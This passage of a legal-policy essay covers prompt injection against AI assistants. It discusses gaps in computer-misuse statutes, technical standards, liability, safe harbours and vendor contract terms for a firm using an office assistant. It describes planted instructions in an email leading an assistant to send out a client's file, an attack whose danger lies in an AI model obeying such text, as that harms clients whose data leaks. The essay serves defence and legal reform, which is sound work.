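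Early rules can also tie the law to the technology of their day. Bennett Moses gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to pay copyright owners for digital copying. Congress designed it around digital tapes, but most copying soon moved to the internet, where the Act brought copyright owners nothing. A law that required every AI assistant to filter incoming text for known injection phrases could become outdated just as badly. Adaptive attackers already get past such filters, and makers would have to spend money on the filters that might have paid for a safer design.

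Laws that specify a goal instead of a technology solve only part of the problem. Bennett Moses explains that a rule requiring cars to stop within a certain distance is better than one requiring a certain kind of brake, because it lets makers choose how to comply. But it would still unfairly exclude a future car that stopped slowly but bounced harmlessly off pedestrians. A rule that everyone must preserve human life would cover every possible car, but it's too vague for an engineer to know what to build. Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" security is somewhat vague in the same way.

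A broad criminal law could also apply to people who mean no harm. If a legislature banned writing text designed to make an AI model disobey its owner, without requiring harmful intent, the ban would cover the 464 people who took part in Gray Swan's competition and security companies that publish examples of attacks.

Narrow readings of existing law protect ordinary users too. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court worried about criminalising "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about shoppers, saying that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", as quoted by MediaPost. Wu goes further, proposing that courts presume an agent carries its user's permission unless the agent's maker uses the session for the maker's own purposes. Amazon would also be exposed if any site could make an agent's visit a federal offence just by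 objecting, because its own agent, "Buy for Me", shops on other retailers' sites.

Wu's test depends on whom the agent was acting for, and it may protect users without protecting attackers. When a stranger's email makes the office assistant send out a client's file, the assistant is acting for the stranger. A court could hold the stranger, and not the employee, responsible for opening that file. But the assistant may be summarising the employee's mail at the same moment, so the court would have to look at each tool call separately. It could do that only if the firm had kept good logs.

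### Repairing particular rules

Bennett Moses doubts that it makes sense to treat law and technology as if they were in a race. On her account, technological change causes four kinds of problem, each concerning a particular rule: a need for a special new rule, uncertainty about an old one, a rule that covers too much or too little, and a rule that has become obsolete, sometimes because it now costs too much to enforce.

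The table of gaps mostly supports her. The difficulties come from particular phrases in particular statutes, while related laws on fraud or data protection apply without much trouble. Britain and Australia seem to have avoided one of the main American problems because the older wording of their statutes covers people who cause access to a computer without entering it themselves. A general lag between law and technology wouldn't explain why countries facing the same threat at the same time are in such different positions.

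But people who cite the pacing problem are right that speed matters when many rules need repair at once, and Congress passes few AI provisions outside one annual bill. Bennett Moses accounts for this in her own conclusion. She wants agencies, courts and law-reform bodies to share the work, since no drafter can write a statute that fits every later technology.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Speed | Gap it can close | Main risk |
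| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amended statute | Usually years | No rule, or an unclear one | It covers too much, or ties the law to today's technology |
| Technical standard | Often years, though experts can revise it without new legislation | An unclear duty, such as "appropriate" security | Makers do the minimum and stop there |
| Liability | Fast to threaten, years to decide | Weak incentives for makers | Victims can't prove fault, or the maker can't pay |
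| Safe harbour | Weeks for one company, years for a statute | Unclear rules on testing | It covers only one company's systems, or shelters careless testers |
| Contract | Days to months | An unclear division of duties between the parties | It doesn't bind attackers, and small buyers have little bargaining power |

Only an amendment would fully resolve the uncertainty about planted instructions in US law. A careful one would cover anyone who intentionally causes a computer to release data they have no right to obtain. It would require that the person knew the owner hadn't agreed, exempt good-faith research, and avoid naming prompt injection. One bill before the U.S. Congress instead lists AI-specific events, including poisoned training data and altered system prompts. Such a list is easy to apply, but it can go out of date, as Article 15's did.

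Amendments also come rarely. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Can the Law Keep Up With Cyber-Attacks on AI?* quotes Betsy Cooper, then director of the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, who warned against laws that nobody can change until an opportunity arises 30 years later. A fixed review date would help, and it fits Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma, which was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep several options open. Genus and Stirling think that later writers took up the first idea but undervalued the second. Safe harbours and contracts are fairly easy to correct because the parties can withdraw or rewrite them.

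Governments can also use contracts to improve AI security. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI?* explains that section 1513 of the latest defence act orders the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and write it into its contracting rules. The department must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes. The same act orders model contract terms for AI bought by the intelligence agencies, though these concern data rights and competition more than security, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Large government buyers can change what suppliers build without a law for the whole market, and other customers may benefit if suppliers sell them the same product.

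### What the office firm can arrange now

The firm can't wait for Congress or the Commission's standards, but it can negotiate changes to its contract with the assistant's vendor at each annual renewal. The most useful change is to the definition of a security incident. If the contract covers only "unauthorised access", the vendor can argue that an assistant that followed instructions planted in an email was using its normal permissions. The firm should ask for a definition that expressly includes any disclosure, message or change that the assistant makes because of instructions in material from outside the firm. It can ask its insurer for the same wording, so that the contract and the policy cover the same incidents.

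The contract should also cover what happens after such an incident. If the vendor had to tell the firm within 24 hours, the firm would have time to prepare its own report to the regulator. The vendor should keep records of each tool call, and of the prompt text at the time the model requested the call, for at least a year. These records would help the firm work out which clients to warn and later help a court decide whose instructions the assistant was following. They will contain client data, so the firm should limit who can read them.

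Compensation is harder to negotiate. In the earlier example, the firm lost €500,000 and could recover only one year's fees, €60,000. A separate cap for data breaches at ten years' fees, or €600,000, would cover the whole loss if the vendor also accepted liability for the €200,000 in lost business. Many vendors will refuse, but the refusal still gives the firm some indication of how much the vendor trusts its own product, and the firm can compare it with a competitor's offer.

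Other clauses are easier for the vendor to accept. It can agree in writing to let the firm test the assistant, as long as the firm uses invented records and stays within its own account. It can promise notice before it changes the model, including any older model that answers some of the requests, since the tests of Fable 5.1 showed how much that can matter. It can name every company that receives the firm's data and agree not to forward requests to anyone else. It can also commit to specific controls, such as blocking outside images, which are much easier to check than a promise of "reasonable security". The contract can also let the firm leave at short notice and take its data, in case the product turns out to be unsafe.

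If the firm runs a website where customers place orders, it also needs terms for other people's agents. The Ninth Circuit left sites free to regulate their users by contract. Mondaq advises retailers to explicitly prohibit automated agents in their terms of use, keep records of warnings and technical blocks, and improve their detection of automated visitors. But a total ban would turn away customers who use agents honestly. The firm could instead admit agents that sign their requests, and require a person to confirm any new delivery address or bank account.
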